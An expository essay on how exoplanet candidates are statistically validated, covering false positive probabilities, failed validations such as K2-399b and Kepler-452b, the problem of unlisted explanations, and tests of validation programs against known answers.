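This survey gives a better idea of the error rate than the K2 cases do, because the team chose its targets mainly by brightness and position in the sky. Eight out of 714 is 1.1%. The true rate for validated planets is probably higher, because some of the 714 already had measured masses and the detailed analysis covered only systems in which a light companion orbits the bright star itself. The team would not have counted a pair of faint stars in the background.

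Cañas and colleagues also noted that the 2016 validation was done before Gaia provided better stellar radii, in a field with many slightly evolved stars, which have begun to expand. The Gaia radii reduce the problem, but they still found it hard to tell a swollen giant planet from a small star without measuring the mass.

### K2-399b, a triple star

By 2022, validation papers routinely reported other checks besides the FPP. For example, *Scaling K2. V. Statistical Validation of 60 New Exoplanets* (2022) gives an FPP of about 1 in 10 million for the planet K2-390b, and reports that the spectrum shows only one star, the images show no companion, and the light stays centred on the target during the dips. The same paper validated K2-399b, with an FPP of 0.078%.

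K2-399 b seemed to be a planet about six times as wide as the Earth, circling its star every 0.76 days. Planets of that size are very rare so close to a star, so it would have been a valuable target. *K2-399 b is not a planet* (Lillo-Box et al., 2024) showed that the dips in the star's light come from two red dwarfs that eclipse each other. The pair orbits a brighter, Sun-like star every 847 days.

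Two kinds of observation showed that the signal came from a pair of red dwarfs eclipsing each other. The supposed planet should have made the bright star move at 20 to 30 metres per second over the 0.76-day period, but any movement at that period was below 4 metres per second. The star's velocity did change by several kilometres per second, but over years. The dip in brightness was also deeper at longer wavelengths, at about 0.23% in the near infrared compared with about 0.02% in blue-green light. Red dwarfs give out most of their light at long wavelengths, so the bright star dilutes their eclipses less there. The two red dwarfs are nearly identical, so their true orbital period is 1.52 days, twice the reported one.

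*Scaling K2. V* validated the planet despite a sign that its star might have an unseen companion. Gaia's RUWE statistic measures how much a star's path across the sky departs from that of a single star. Values above 1.4 often point to a companion, and this star had 5.89. The paper mentioned the value but accepted the planet because the dips came from the target's position. That is evidence against background stars, but not against a bound companion.

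A high RUWE is a useful warning, but a low one offers little reassurance, because 24 of the 28 companions that Cañas and colleagues studied orbit stars with values below 1.4. Measuring the star's velocity over a long enough period, or the transit in several colours, would have been a much more reliable test of K2-399b.

### Did the inputs fail, or the method?

Cabrera and colleagues blamed the errors on the inputs rather than on "a failure of the design of the validation procedure". They have a good case, because most of the errors have an identifiable cause, and correcting it would have changed the calculation.

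Wrong inputs can also make a real planet look like a false positive. Crossfield and colleagues calculated an FPP of 45% for K2-9b, almost ten times the value first published, because they overestimated the size of its star. The planet passed when better data on the star were used. They also calculated an FPP of 84% for K2-31b, which radial velocity measurements had already confirmed. That planet only grazes the edge of its star during transit, so the fit gave it an impossibly large radius.

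The defence is weaker for K2-76b, because even with the correct period, a star of Jupiter's size would have looked like a planet in transit. It is also weaker for K2-399b, because newer validation programs strongly favour the triple star. Lillo-Box and colleagues asked developers to check the priors their programs give to different arrangements of stars, which are part of the method.

Even where the inputs were entirely to blame, someone who has to decide whether to trust a planet needs the probability that it is false for any reason. Suppose that q is the probability that an important input is badly wrong, and r is the probability that the object is false when that happens. Then:

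total error probability = (1 − q) × FPP + q × r

Suppose a giant planet has an FPP of 0.01%. If q is 3.5%, the share of Kepler host stars whose radii were wrong by more than a factor of two, and r is 20%, an invented figure, the total is 0.7%. That is about 70 times the FPP, so even an FPP of zero would hardly lower it. For a small planet r would be much lower, because a planet twice as wide as the Earth would still be planet-sized if its radius doubled.

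Cabrera and colleagues were therefore mostly right about the cause of the three errors they found. But a false positive probability (FPP) that leaves out the chance of a wrong input is not the full probability that a validation is wrong. Once the FPP is very small, checking the star's radius and the source of the light reduces that full probability more than lowering the FPP by another factor of ten.

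### How a planet leaves the catalogues

Catalogues usually withdraw a planet after a peer-reviewed paper shows, from new data or a reanalysis of old data, that the object is not a planet. The NASA Exoplanet Archive keeps a public list of objects it has removed, and it can also flag a planet if published work casts doubt on its status.

Catalogues can be slow to correct a planet's status. In January 2022 a journal accepted a paper arguing that Kepler-699b and Kepler-840b are not planets, but the archive still listed both as confirmed in June. K2-399b was a "confirmed planet", in the loose sense, in both of the main catalogues when Lillo-Box and colleagues wrote their paper. Lillo-Box and colleagues asked astronomers to agree on a common protocol for confirming planets.

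A planet can lose its validated status without being shown to be false. Crossfield and colleagues found a faint star near the validated planet K2-13b. The star was bright enough to cause the dips, so they proposed returning the planet to candidate status. Kepler-452b became a candidate again because of doubts about instrument noise. A planet does not lose its status just because a second team fails to validate it. Mayo and colleagues could not validate 15 planets that others had validated, often because their rules were stricter or the FPP fell just above their limit.

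Some objects first classified as false positives were later validated as planets. Crossfield and colleagues classified K2-111b as a false positive, but a later, better run of vespa favoured a planet, and Mayo and colleagues validated it.

A smaller problem is that the old name remains in the literature. A number such as K2-51 is reserved for systems with planets, so Shporer and colleagues used the star's older catalogue number, EPIC 202900527, and gave its companion a capital B, as astronomers do for stars. The 2016 paper still lists K2-51b as a planet with an FPP of about 0.1%.

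## Explanations missing from the list

The validation formula divides all the probability among the explanations on its list, so an unlisted explanation receives none. Morton and colleagues call this a built-in weakness of the approach, because the most probable explanation on the list can still describe the data badly. The invented candidate, for example, has a calculated false positive probability (FPP) of 0.56%. If the list omitted a fourth source of such dips, a tenth as probable as the planet, the true FPP would be 9.6%, but the calculation would still give 0.56%. A sharp image that ruled out most background binaries would lower the calculated FPP to 0.30%, but the true FPP would still be above 9%.

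An explanation missing from the list is harder to notice than a wrong input, such as a star's radius, which someone can recheck. This applies both to lists of what could have caused a planet-like signal and to lists of how an AI system's claim could be false. In the best-documented case from astronomy, the list left out the possibility that the telescope itself had produced the signal.

### Kepler-452b

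*Discovery and Validation of Kepler-452b* (Jenkins, Twicken and colleagues, 2015) reported a planet about 1.6 times as wide as the Earth, in a 385-day orbit around a star much like the Sun. It would receive only 10% more light than the Earth. The evidence was four dips in the star's brightness over four years, each 0.02% deep and about ten and a half hours long. A search in 2013 had missed them, probably because its checks against false alarms were too strict. The dips turned up the next year in a test run of new software.

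Using BLENDER, the team found that a planet was 424 times as probable as all the eclipsing-star explanations combined, which gives the planet a probability of 99.76%. They tested separately for noise by repeatedly drawing four random moments from the star's light curve outside the dips. They calculated that the probability of such a draw adding up to a signal as strong as the real one was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Like a p-value, this is not the probability that noise produced the signal, and the team did not use it to calculate the odds of 424 to 1.

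It also depends on how well the model describes the noise. An early theoretical estimate implied that fewer than one false alarm would pass Kepler's detection threshold in the entire mission, but thousands did. In *Kepler's Earth-like Planets Should Not Be Confirmed Without Independent Detection*, Mullally, Thompson and colleagues (2018) examined weak signals with periods of 200 to 500 days, the range that includes Kepler-452b. Kepler's final search found 3,341 of them. An automated screening program called the Robovetter rejected 3,274 and passed 67 as candidates.

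In tests on data without transits, the Robovetter caught 98.3% of false alarms in this range. If it did equally well on the real data, it missed about 56 false alarms, and only 11 of the 67 candidates, or 16%, would be real. The share is this low because false alarms outnumbered real transits by about 300 to 1.

False alarms are so common here because a planet with a period of about a year crosses its star only three or four times in four years. A few spurious dips in a light curve can easily fall at equal intervals by chance, whereas five or more rarely do. Kepler-452b's dips are very hard to tell apart by eye from those of a known false alarm. Mullally and colleagues printed the two side by side and revealed only at the end of the paper which was which.

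The 16% is an average for a broad group, so the team also tried narrower groups. The Robovetter scores each signal from 0 to 1 on how clearly it passed the tests, and Kepler-452b got 0.77.

| Group of weak, long-period candidates | Estimated share that are real |
|---|---|
| All | 16% |
| Around ordinary stars with less variable light | About 50% |
| The same, without periods of 360 to 380 days | 54% |
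| Around ordinary stars, with a score above 0.77 | 92% |

The 92% is based on nine candidates, and one more false alarm in the test data would change it by 8 percentage points. Kepler-452b was also at the bottom of that group's range of scores, so its own figure is probably lower than 92%. No group reached 99%, and Mullally and colleagues concluded that Kepler-452b should be a candidate again.

### Searching data without planets

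The Kepler team measured the false alarm rate by altering the real data so that they no longer contained detectable transits, then running the same search and Robovetter on the altered data. *A Probabilistic Approach to Kepler Completeness and Reliability for Exoplanet Occurrence Rates* (2019) describes this as creating a ground truth, because any candidate found in those data must be a false alarm.

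One way to do this is inversion, which turns the light curve upside down. Real transits become brief brightenings, which the search ignores, and upward bumps in the noise become dips. This works if the noise is as likely to produce a bump as a dip, which is true of some of Kepler's electronic noise but not of cosmic rays. When a cosmic ray hits the detector, a pixel suddenly loses sensitivity and slowly recovers, and the search responds differently to this signal once it is inverted. There is also only one way to invert the data.

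Scrambling cuts the light curve into blocks of three months or a year and puts them in a different order. Each kink keeps its shape, but the dips of a planet with a year-long orbit no longer come at regular intervals. Scrambling can produce many data sets, but each must be searched in full, so the team made only three. The signals of short-period planets survive scrambling because their dips repeat within a block, but this does not matter for long-period signals like Kepler-452b's.

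Both methods work only if the artificial false alarms resemble the real ones. *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII* (2017), the paper on the final catalogue, gives an example of how they could differ. If electronic noise caused all the artificial false alarms but only a few of the real ones, the measured rate would be wrong. Inverted and scrambled data each produced fewer signals than the real data, but together they had roughly the right distribution of periods. Mullally and colleagues could not say how large the remaining error was, or in which direction. Astronomers can therefore add false alarms to the list of explanations with a measured prior, but they cannot use this method to measure noise that both inversion and scrambling remove.

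The altered data also contained a few false alarms with periods of about 25 days and nearly 50 dips each, although so many unrelated kinks are extremely unlikely to line up. In *Re-Evaluating Small Long-Period Confirmed Planets From Kepler*, Burke, Mullally and colleagues suspected that faint variations in the stars themselves were the cause. They took the finding as a reason to measure false alarm rates instead of relying on expectations.

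### Other planets near the detection limit

Burke and colleagues added false alarms to the validation formula as a separate explanation. The false alarms that pass the Robovetter look just like planet candidates, so the team gave the planet and false-alarm explanations the same likelihood. The odds between the two then depend only on their priors, which the team estimated by counting.

Around 75,522 well-behaved stars, the real data contained 346 small candidates. The four altered data sets contained 51 false alarms in total, or about 13 each. An average of 13 is only 4% of 346, but the false alarms were concentrated among weak signals with few dips. For a signal like Kepler-452b's, the ratio of false alarms to planets was 0.86.

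Burke and colleagues concluded that Kepler-452b was still slightly more likely to be a planet than a false alarm, with a planet probability of 1/(1 + 0.86), or 54%. But they had counted every candidate in the real data as a planet, including any false alarms, and they acknowledged that this made the planet prior too high. If 86 of every 100 such candidates are false alarms, only 14% are planets, close to the 16% that Mullally and colleagues found by subtraction. Neither 54% nor 14% is high enough to validate Kepler-452b as a planet, but 14% would mean it is probably a false alarm.

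The team also recalculated how much a candidate's odds of being a planet increase when its star has other candidates. The final catalogue includes weaker signals and has more candidates for the same number of stars, so coincidences are more common and the increase is only about half as large as in earlier work. For Kepler-186f, a small planet in a system with several, the ratio of false alarms to planets was 0.54. Dividing by 14, a cautious value of the increase for systems with three or more candidates, gives 0.039. This corresponds to a 96% probability that Kepler-186f is a planet, down from more than 99.7% in earlier work, so it lost its validation too.

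Even 96% may be too high. Mullally and colleagues point out that false alarms from the instrument cluster in certain parts of the detector and around certain types of star. A star with one false alarm can therefore be more likely to have another.

Some results also changed with the software. Between the last two versions, the measured strength of the same signal typically shifted by 0.8 times the noise level. With the older measurements, Kepler-186f would have stayed validated and Kepler-441b would not have. Burke and colleagues listed Kepler-441b and four other single planets as having a significant chance of falling below 99% if someone processed the data differently. Most validated Kepler planets have much stronger signals, so this problem does not affect them.

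### A planet can lose validation and still exist

Nobody has shown that Kepler-452b does not exist. A different telescope could settle the question by detecting another transit, because it would not share Kepler's instrumental noise. Burke and colleagues considered Hubble the only realistic choice. Velocity measurements were not precise enough for such small planets, and the star was unlikely to be well placed for a ground-based telescope at the hour of a transit. Hubble should measure a single transit about twice as precisely as Kepler did. By 2019 the team had begun a trial with Kepler-62f, a planet with a stronger signal.

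A later analysis of the Kepler data, *Gaussian processes and Nested Sampling Applied to Kepler's Small Long-Period Exoplanet Candidates* (Matesic, Rowe and colleagues, 2024), favours the planet. It fitted each light curve with a flexible noise model in which neighbouring measurements are correlated, then with the same model plus a transit. For Kepler-452b, the Bayes factor favoured a transit by tens of billions to one (its natural logarithm was 24.9). The signal was among the five strongest of the 20 studied.

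These odds are not credible as they stand. Most of the 20 signals were weak enough to be in the range where false alarms are common, yet the comparison did not strongly favour noise for any of them. Matesic and colleagues warned that their scale might be miscalibrated and planned to test it with artificial transits. Their comparison also allowed only two explanations, a planet or noise, so a sharp instrumental dip that the noise model could not reproduce would count as evidence for a planet. The result is a good reason to observe Kepler-452b again, but it does not restore 99% confidence that the planet exists.

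### A prior for the unknown

Morton and colleagues saw two ways to deal with an incomplete list. They could require the winning explanation to fit the data well in absolute terms, or add explanations for signals that fit nothing else. They chose the second and added two artificial models to vespa for dips of unspecified cause. The "boxy" model covers dips with steeper sides than any simulated planet produces, and the "long" model covers dips that last longer than 99% of those from simulated planets.

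Each model has a prior of 5 × 10⁻⁵, because the team expected about ten such signals among Kepler's 200,000 stars. The "long" model was the most probable explanation for 526 signals that astronomers had already classified as false positives. That is more than 50 times the expected number, though the comparison is loose because screening had removed those signals from the list of candidates. The models help flag dips with strange shapes, but they can't identify an unknown source whose dips look just like a planet's, so the team validated only planets whose signals were more than ten times as strong as the noise.

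A catch-all model that did cover such dips would need a very low prior. If unknown sources in the invented example had a prior of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and fit the dip as well as a planet does, the FPP would rise from 0.56% to about 15%. To keep it below 1%, the prior would have to be below 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, or about one convincing unknown imitator per 750,000 stars. Kepler observed too few stars to establish such a low rate by finding no imitators.

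Asking how rare an unknown imitator must be for the conclusion to hold can therefore be more useful than guessing a prior for it. Inverted and scrambled data give at least part of the answer for false alarms, but no such data exist for many other claims.

### Unconceived alternatives

Philosophers call the statement "none of the listed explanations is true" the catch-all hypothesis. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true, but nobody can calculate what an unknown explanation would predict. In 1990 the philosopher Wesley Salmon called this problem intractable, because solving it would mean predicting the future course of science. He recommended comparing only explanations that someone has proposed. This comparison gives the odds of one explanation against another, but not the probability that either is true.

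Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists have often accepted a theory because they had not yet thought of an alternative that the same evidence supported equally well, and that today's scientists are probably in the same position. He also accepted that people can sometimes be confident of having considered every plausible explanation, but it is hard to know when that confidence is justified.

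The search for life on other planets is an extreme case, because nobody has a confirmed example of alien life or a complete list of what might be mistaken for it. *Confidence of Life Detection* (Vickers, Cowie and colleagues, 2023) describes several claims for which other explanations emerged that the original researchers had not considered. In 1957 an astronomer thought that features in the spectrum of Mars made plant life there "extremely likely", but they came from deuterium in the Earth's atmosphere. In 1996 a team argued that only life could explain a combination of features in a Martian meteorite, and over the next 26 years other researchers found explanations that did not involve life. A 2016 paper reported fossils 3.7 billion years old, and within two years a rival explanation was proposed, that they were deformed rock.

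These examples show that such mistakes happen, but not how often, because Vickers and colleagues chose them as warnings and there are no confirmed discoveries of alien life to compare them with.

They distinguish whether researchers have ruled out the known imitators from how thoroughly anyone has looked for others. Without relying on a rate, they argue that ruling out all the known imitators means very little if the search for them has hardly begun. They think this is true of most possible signs of life, including a mixture of oxygen and methane in a planet's atmosphere, which many researchers consider one of the best signs.

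Suppose astronomers find that mixture on a planet where the prior probability of life was 10%, and suppose life would certainly produce it. The probability of life rises to 100% if lifeless planets never have the mixture, and stays at 10% if they always do. Someone with no idea how often lifeless planets have it can only say that the probability is between 10% and 100%. Vickers and colleagues object that a value chosen from the middle would describe one person's opinion rather than how likely the signal is to come from life.

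### How many planets would it take?

Kipping (2026), in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, calculated what happens if astronomers admit that they know nothing about the imitators. Imagine a perfect instrument that looks for one sign of life on N planets. Let f be the fraction of planets where life produces the sign, and C the probability that something else produces it. The probability that a planet tests positive is then

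1 − (1 − f)(1 − C)

Kipping gave every value of f and C between 0 and 1 the same prior probability, and compared the hypothesis that life produces the sign somewhere in the sample with the hypothesis that it does so nowhere. The best possible result for life is that all N planets test positive. Even then, the Bayes factor in favour of life is only

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

This sum grows very slowly. For 25 planets, about the number that NASA's proposed Habitable Worlds Observatory might survey, it is 3.9. Kipping counts 10 as strong evidence, and reaching it would take 12,366 planets, all with positive results. Under two other priors that are also intended to be agnostic, it would take tens of trillions. Under the first prior, strong evidence against life would take only nine planets, all with negative results.

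The reason for this imbalance is that imitators on nearly every planet explain a long run of positives as well as life on nearly every planet does. Astronomers could avoid the problem by assuming an upper limit for C, but the result depends heavily on the limit:

| Highest value allowed for C | Planets needed, all positive |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 83 |
| 0.999 | 461 |
| 0.9999 | 2,165 |
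| 1 | 12,366 |

Kipping argues that nobody could justify a limit of 0.999 over one of 0.9999, so it is safest to set none. But the table also shows that the result depends heavily on one extreme possibility. Excluding the top 1% of the range, where unknown processes imitate life on more than 99 planets in 100, reduces the requirement from 12,366 planets to 83. Treating all values of C as equally probable is also a substantive assumption, since it means that on average half of all lifeless planets would test positive. And the calculation uses only the number of positives, whereas a detailed spectrum might help to distinguish life from an imitator. Kipping has shown that a count of positives cannot overcome complete ignorance about imitators, but astronomers may already know something about them.

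His proposed solution is to compare two groups of planets where imitators are equally common but life is not. If one group has many more positives than the other, imitators alone are a poor explanation. With 12 planets in each group, there are 169 possible pairs of results, and 40 of them would be strong evidence for life. The pairs are not equally likely, so this does not mean a 24% chance of success.

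Suitable groups are hard to find. A random split would not work, because life would be equally common in both groups. Choosing planets by temperature might make life more common in one group, but it would probably also change the chemistry that produces imitators. Kipping tentatively suggests comparing planets alone in their star's habitable zone with planets that have a neighbour there, from which life might have spread. He admits that this could fail in several ways, and that nobody knows whether there are enough such systems nearby.

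Kepler's altered data use the same idea, but the groups are easier to choose. Inversion and scrambling remove the transits from one group and leave most of the noise unchanged, so the difference in the number of candidates estimates how many are real. Both comparisons fail unless imitators are equally common in the two groups.

### Confidence in words

When nobody can justify a number, Vickers and colleagues recommend instead the confidence scale that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has used for more than 20 years. A committee judges how strong the evidence is and how much experts agree, then combines the two into a grade from "low" to "very high" confidence.

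They prefer this to a seven-step scale that other astrobiologists proposed in 2021. A claim reaches the fourth step when researchers have ruled out all known sources other than life. Vickers and colleagues object that confidence at that step could be very high or very low, depending on how thoroughly anyone has looked for unknown sources.

A new claim can legitimately have no grade on the IPCC scale, because experts need time to examine it before anyone can say whether they agree. The 2016 fossil claim would have started without a grade and been graded "low" after the rival explanation appeared.

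The scale accounts for unknown explanations only indirectly, through experts who are cautious enough to disagree. If they all overlook the same possibility, they will agree and the grade will be too high. Vickers and colleagues recognise the danger of overconfidence and suggest involving historians and philosophers, who know more cases of it. That may make the experts more cautious, but it cannot supply the missing explanation. The grade is also verbal, so it cannot be used in the rule that compares an error probability with the harms of accepting and of waiting.

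A number and a grade can be used together if the number gives the odds among the listed explanations and the grade describes how thoroughly people have looked for others. In 2015, Kepler-452b could have been reported with odds of 424 to 1 for a planet over eclipsing stars, and with low confidence that the list was complete. There was already a reason for low confidence, because some of the astronomers who later withdrew its validation had warned that same year that Kepler was finding suspiciously many weak signals with periods of about a year.

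## Testing validation methods against known answers

Astronomers can test a validation program by running it on signals whose cause they already know. Morton and colleagues explained that this is difficult because astronomers mostly use validation when nobody can confirm the planet in another way, so they seldom learn whether the calculation was right. To "validate the validations", Morton's team had to rely on candidates that other observers had followed up for their own reasons.

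### Giant candidates with measured velocities

The most useful set came from Alexandre Santerne and colleagues, who spent years measuring velocities for 129 giant candidates from Kepler. They confirmed 45 planets and identified 48 eclipsing binaries, 3 brown dwarfs, and 15 contaminating binaries, whose light had mixed with the target's. They could not determine what the other 18 were. vespa had produced a false positive probability (FPP) for 120 of the 129:

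| What the survey found | Number | Number with an FPP | Mean FPP | Median FPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | 45 | 43 | 10% | 0.004% |
| Brown dwarf | 3 | 3 | 1.2% | 0.26% |
| Eclipsing binary | 48 | 43 | 75% | 97% |
| Contaminating binary | 15 | 13 | 78% | 99% |
| Undetermined | 18 | 18 | 31% | 1% |

Morton and colleagues considered this strong evidence that vespa is reliable, and the medians support that conclusion. The means are less impressive because a minority of the FPPs were badly wrong. Four confirmed planets had FPPs above 50%. Three had transits that came early or late, which distorts the stacked dip, and the fourth only grazes its star. Mistakes like these leave real planets out of a catalogue without causing any stars to be listed as planets.

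The averages are less informative about the opposite mistake, validating an eclipsing binary as a planet. Half of the 43 eclipsing binaries had FPPs of at least 97%, so for the mean to be 75%, the other half must have averaged about 50%. Some of those may have been below 1%, low enough for validation, but the mean and median aren't enough to determine how many.

We can roughly check calibration by adding up the FPPs, because the sum should be close to the number of false positives if the FPPs are calibrated. For the 102 signals with both an FPP and a known cause, the sum is about 47, but the survey found 59 false positives, or 56 without the brown dwarfs. vespa's FPPs for these giants were therefore too low on average, although they separated planets from binaries well. The group may include signals that would have failed the other checks Morton and colleagues required before validating a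 planet, so the shortfall does not apply directly to their catalogue.

The brown dwarfs had low FPPs because they are about as wide as giant planets and vespa does not estimate a companion's mass. The mean and median imply that two of the three had FPPs below 1%. Of the 48 companions the survey identified as planets or brown dwarfs, 3 (6%) were brown dwarfs. A giant candidate from this group could therefore have an FPP near zero and still have a roughly 6% chance of being a brown dwarf.

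### Infrared depths and distant binaries

Jean-Michel Désert and colleagues observed the transits of 50 Kepler candidates in the infrared with the Spitzer space telescope and compared the transit depths with those in visible light. They estimated that fewer than 8% of the candidates, or at most three or four, were false positives.

vespa gave four of the 50 an FPP above 10%. Two of these were in systems with known timing variations, and the other two, at 90% and 81%, were probably real false positives. Of the remaining 46, all but two had FPPs below 1%. The two studies agree, but Morton and colleagues acknowledged that this was not quite a comparison with the truth. Désert's team had based its estimate on a probability calculation much like Morton and Johnson's, so both results could contain the same error.

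Morton and colleagues also tried vespa on signals that they knew to be false. The Kepler team had traced 980 signals to other stars because the dips matched those of a known source in period and timing. For 187 of them, the match was the only evidence against a planet. Just 15 of those met the requirements for a strong signal at the target's position, and vespa gave 3 of the 15 an FPP below 1%. Morton and colleagues divided 3 by 980 and concluded that very little contamination of this kind would get through. The 0.06% that they added to every FPP comes from this estimate. But most of the protection came from the earlier checks, which left only 15 signals for vespa to catch, and it missed one in five of those.

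### A test that also set the limits

Giacalone and colleagues tested TRICERATOPS on 28 confirmed planets and 40 false positives, in a trial meant to resemble the situation of someone with a new candidate. For each signal, they used data from only the first month-long TESS observing period in which it appeared. They left out instrumental false alarms, which the program does not consider, and objects that seemed more than eight times as wide as the Earth.

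The FPP was not reliable by itself because false positives often had low FPPs when the signal was less than 15 times as strong as the noise. Adding a limit on the nearby false positive probability (NFPP) solved this problem for the 68 signals. However, the team chose both limits after seeing where the planets and false positives fell, so the same signals cannot show how well the limits work on new ones. Even a new sample of 68 would be too small to measure an error rate near 1%.

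The trial also led the team to remove a prior from TRICERATOPS. The first version took into account that planets in short orbits are 10 to 100 times as common as stellar companions in short orbits, but it classified false positives as planets. Adding a correct prior to a correct calculation should not make the results worse, so either some other part of the calculation already favoured planets too much, or the sample contained unusually many false positives.

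Giacalone and colleagues then repeated the test using 30-minute exposures instead of two-minute ones. This time 18 planets and two false positives met the limits for "likely planets", and no stricter limits separated the two groups well enough for validation.

They also examined 30 candidates whose signals other telescopes had traced to neighbouring stars. TRICERATOPS would not have validated any of them, and it gave 17 an NFPP above 10%. In 28 cases, several neighbours were bright enough to have produced the signal, and the program ranked the true source first in only 10 of them. A high NFPP is therefore a good reason to observe the neighbours, but the program's ranking does not reliably identify which one produced the signal.

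### Programs that learn from past candidates

A machine-learning classifier learns from examples, so it does not need a formula for each explanation. Its developers give it thousands of past signals labelled "planet" or "false positive", along with measurements such as the depth and shape of each dip. Training adjusts the classifier until its scores separate the two groups. A score of 0.99 does not automatically mean a 99% probability.

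Developers can turn scores into probabilities with two corrections. First, they can take labelled signals that they did not use in training, group them by score, and count the planets in each group. If 95 of 100 signals with scores near 0.99 are planets, a score of 0.99 should count as 95%. They must also correct for any difference between the share of planets in the training examples and the share among new candidates. Suppose half the training examples were planets and a calibrated score gives odds of 9 to 1 for a planet. If false positives outnumber planets by three to one among the new candidates, the odds fall to 9 to 3, or 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

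David Armstrong and colleagues used this approach in *Exoplanet Validation with Machine Learning*. They trained four kinds of classifier on Kepler signals and combined the scores with priors for the possible false positives. To be validated, a candidate needed more than a high score. *ExoMiner* (2021) lists the conditions:

- All four classifiers had to give a planet probability above 99%.
- vespa had to give an FPP below 1%.
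- The signal had to be more than 10.5 times as strong as the noise.
- The candidate had to pass two tests for outliers.

The outlier tests matter because a classifier can give a confident score to a signal unlike anything in its training data. Fifty new planets met the conditions. Since the team required vespa to agree, these validations are probably more reliable than those from either method alone, but they are not evidence that the two methods agree.

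The methods gave conflicting results for many other candidates. The team listed signals that its classifiers rated above 99% but that vespa, rerun with distances from Gaia, did not validate. On closer examination, most of these conflicts seemed to favour the classifiers. The team still advised against validating planets with either method alone until the differences were fully explained.

*ExoMiner* describes a neural network that examines the same kinds of diagnostic tests as human experts do, and uses it to validate 301 planets. With the acceptance threshold set so that 99% of accepted signals in the test set were planets, the network found 93.6% of the planets there, compared with 76.3% for the best earlier classifier. The paper warns that any classifier needs extra scrutiny before astronomers use it for validation.

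The 99% also depends on how common false positives are in the test set, so it may not hold for other surveys. The false positive rate among TESS candidates is uncertain, since *Identification of the Top TESS Objects of Interest for Atmospheric Characterization* cites estimates between 15% and 47%, depending on the planet and the star.

If some of the "planets" in a classifier's training data were labeled that way because vespa accepted them, the classifier will partly learn to reproduce vespa's decisions, including its mistakes. Andreas Hadjigeorghiou and colleagues largely avoided this problem with RAVEN, a program for TESS candidates introduced in 2025, by training it on simulations. They inserted artificial planets and eight kinds of astrophysical false positive into real TESS light curves, so they knew the cause of every artificial signal. They also added real signals, mostly from variable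 stars and instrumental effects, because nobody can simulate every kind of noise.

They then tested RAVEN on 1,361 TESS candidates that astronomers had already classified, and it classified 91% of them correctly. Of the signals it gave a probability above 90%, 97% were planets, but these made up only 66% of the planets in the sample. That result supports using RAVEN to rank candidates, but it provides little evidence about RAVEN's accuracy at the 99% level required for validation, where a few wrong labels in the test set could change the measured error rate considerably.

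### Why vespa and TRICERATOPS disagree

Giacalone and colleagues also ran vespa on their 68 signals. Where TRICERATOPS gave a low FPP, vespa usually did too. But vespa gave many of the false positives lower FPPs than TRICERATOPS did, especially those caused by neighbouring stars. Vespa assumes that the user has already ruled out the neighbours, so a user who skipped that step could have validated some of these false positives.

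Several signals had FPPs low enough for validation when calculated with vespa but not with TRICERATOPS. Much of this difference came from the possibility that a planet orbits an unseen companion of the target. When the team removed that possibility from TRICERATOPS, the results became more consistent. The differences in these cases were mostly due to how each program defines a false positive, rather than to the data.

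Agreement between the two programs is also weaker evidence than it seems. Both use the same model of the Galaxy to simulate background stars. In this comparison they also received the same transit data and catalogued stellar properties, so an error in a star's catalogued radius could make both results wrong.

In 2023, vespa's developers recommended that astronomers retire it and use TRICERATOPS instead. Nobody was maintaining vespa or updating it for newer astronomical data. The program's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *VESPA*, now opens with this advice. The recommendation did not change the status of the more than one thousand planets that vespa had helped to validate, but the velocity and Spitzer comparisons describe a program its developers no longer recommend. TRICERATOPS uses different priors and a different list of explanations, so those results do not carry over to it and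 it needs separate tests.

### Taking the images away

Astronomers can test how much a validation depends on one piece of evidence even without knowing the right answers. Collier and colleagues ran TRICERATOPS on 443 TESS candidates, 264 of which had a high-resolution image. They calculated the FPP for those 264 with and without the image, keeping everything else the same and averaging 20 runs each time. Of the 68 planets validated with an image, 49 (72%) failed validation without it.

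| Planet's radius (Earth = 1) | Validated with an image | Failed without it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.7 | 22 | 22 | 100% |
| 1.7 to 4 | 40 | 25 | 63% |
| Above 4 | 6 | 2 | 33% |

Validating small planets depends more on images because many kinds of companion star could produce an equally shallow dip in starlight. The image was decisive for 83% of the validated planets around red dwarfs, but for only 53% of those around K dwarfs, which are somewhat larger and hotter.

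Without their images, none of the 49 looked like a probable false positive. The highest FPP was 13%, for TOI-4324b, whose FPP with the image was below 1 in 100 million. The 72% therefore depends on the limit. At 1.5%, most of these planets need their image to pass, but at 15% none would.

To find out which explanations the images were ruling out, Collier and colleagues restored one group at a time, with the probability it had before the image. Restoring the explanations that involve a star bound to the target undid all 49 validations, while restoring those that involve background stars undid none. The most important explanation was a planet orbiting an unseen companion star. For most of these candidates, the image helped to establish which star the planet orbits, and therefore how large it is, more than whether the planet exists. vespa would not have counted a planet orbiting a companion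 as a false positive, so the same experiment with vespa would probably have shown a smaller effect.

Collier and colleagues validated 26% of the 264 candidates with images but only 7% of those without. When they ignored the images, the rate for the same 264 candidates fell to 7% too. This suggests that the gap is not mainly due to astronomers' tendency to take images of candidates that already look promising.

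Small changes to other inputs also affected some results. When the team recalculated the FPPs with slightly refined periods and transit times, the typical value hardly changed, but eight candidates moved just over a limit, and the team left them out of its catalogue.

The experiment measures how much validation depends on the images. It can't measure accuracy, because nobody knows which of the 49 are real. A mistake in an image would matter most for the eight validated planets that are especially suitable for atmospheric studies with the James Webb Space Telescope, because none of them would pass validation without its image.

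### The candidates that nobody can test

The comparisons with known answers used signals that somebody had been able to check, which tend to come from large planets or bright stars. But of the 2,857 signals for which Morton and colleagues considered vespa most reliable, only 12% came from candidates more than ten times as wide as the Earth, and almost 80% came from candidates less than four times as wide.

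How well a program validates giant planets is weak evidence of how well it validates small ones. Giants are a harder test in that far more of their candidates are false and some are brown dwarfs, but an easier one in that a deep dip has a clear shape. Results for small candidates depend mostly on the priors, so a program could do well on giants and still assume the wrong frequency for small planets. Small candidates are also more likely to be instrumental false alarms, which Giacalone and colleagues excluded from their trial.

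Tests also leave out the cases that follow-up could not resolve. In the velocity survey, these were 18 of the 129 candidates, and about half of them had FPPs of 1% or less. If several of those were false positives, vespa's record at the level that matters for validation would look much worse, but they may all be planets.

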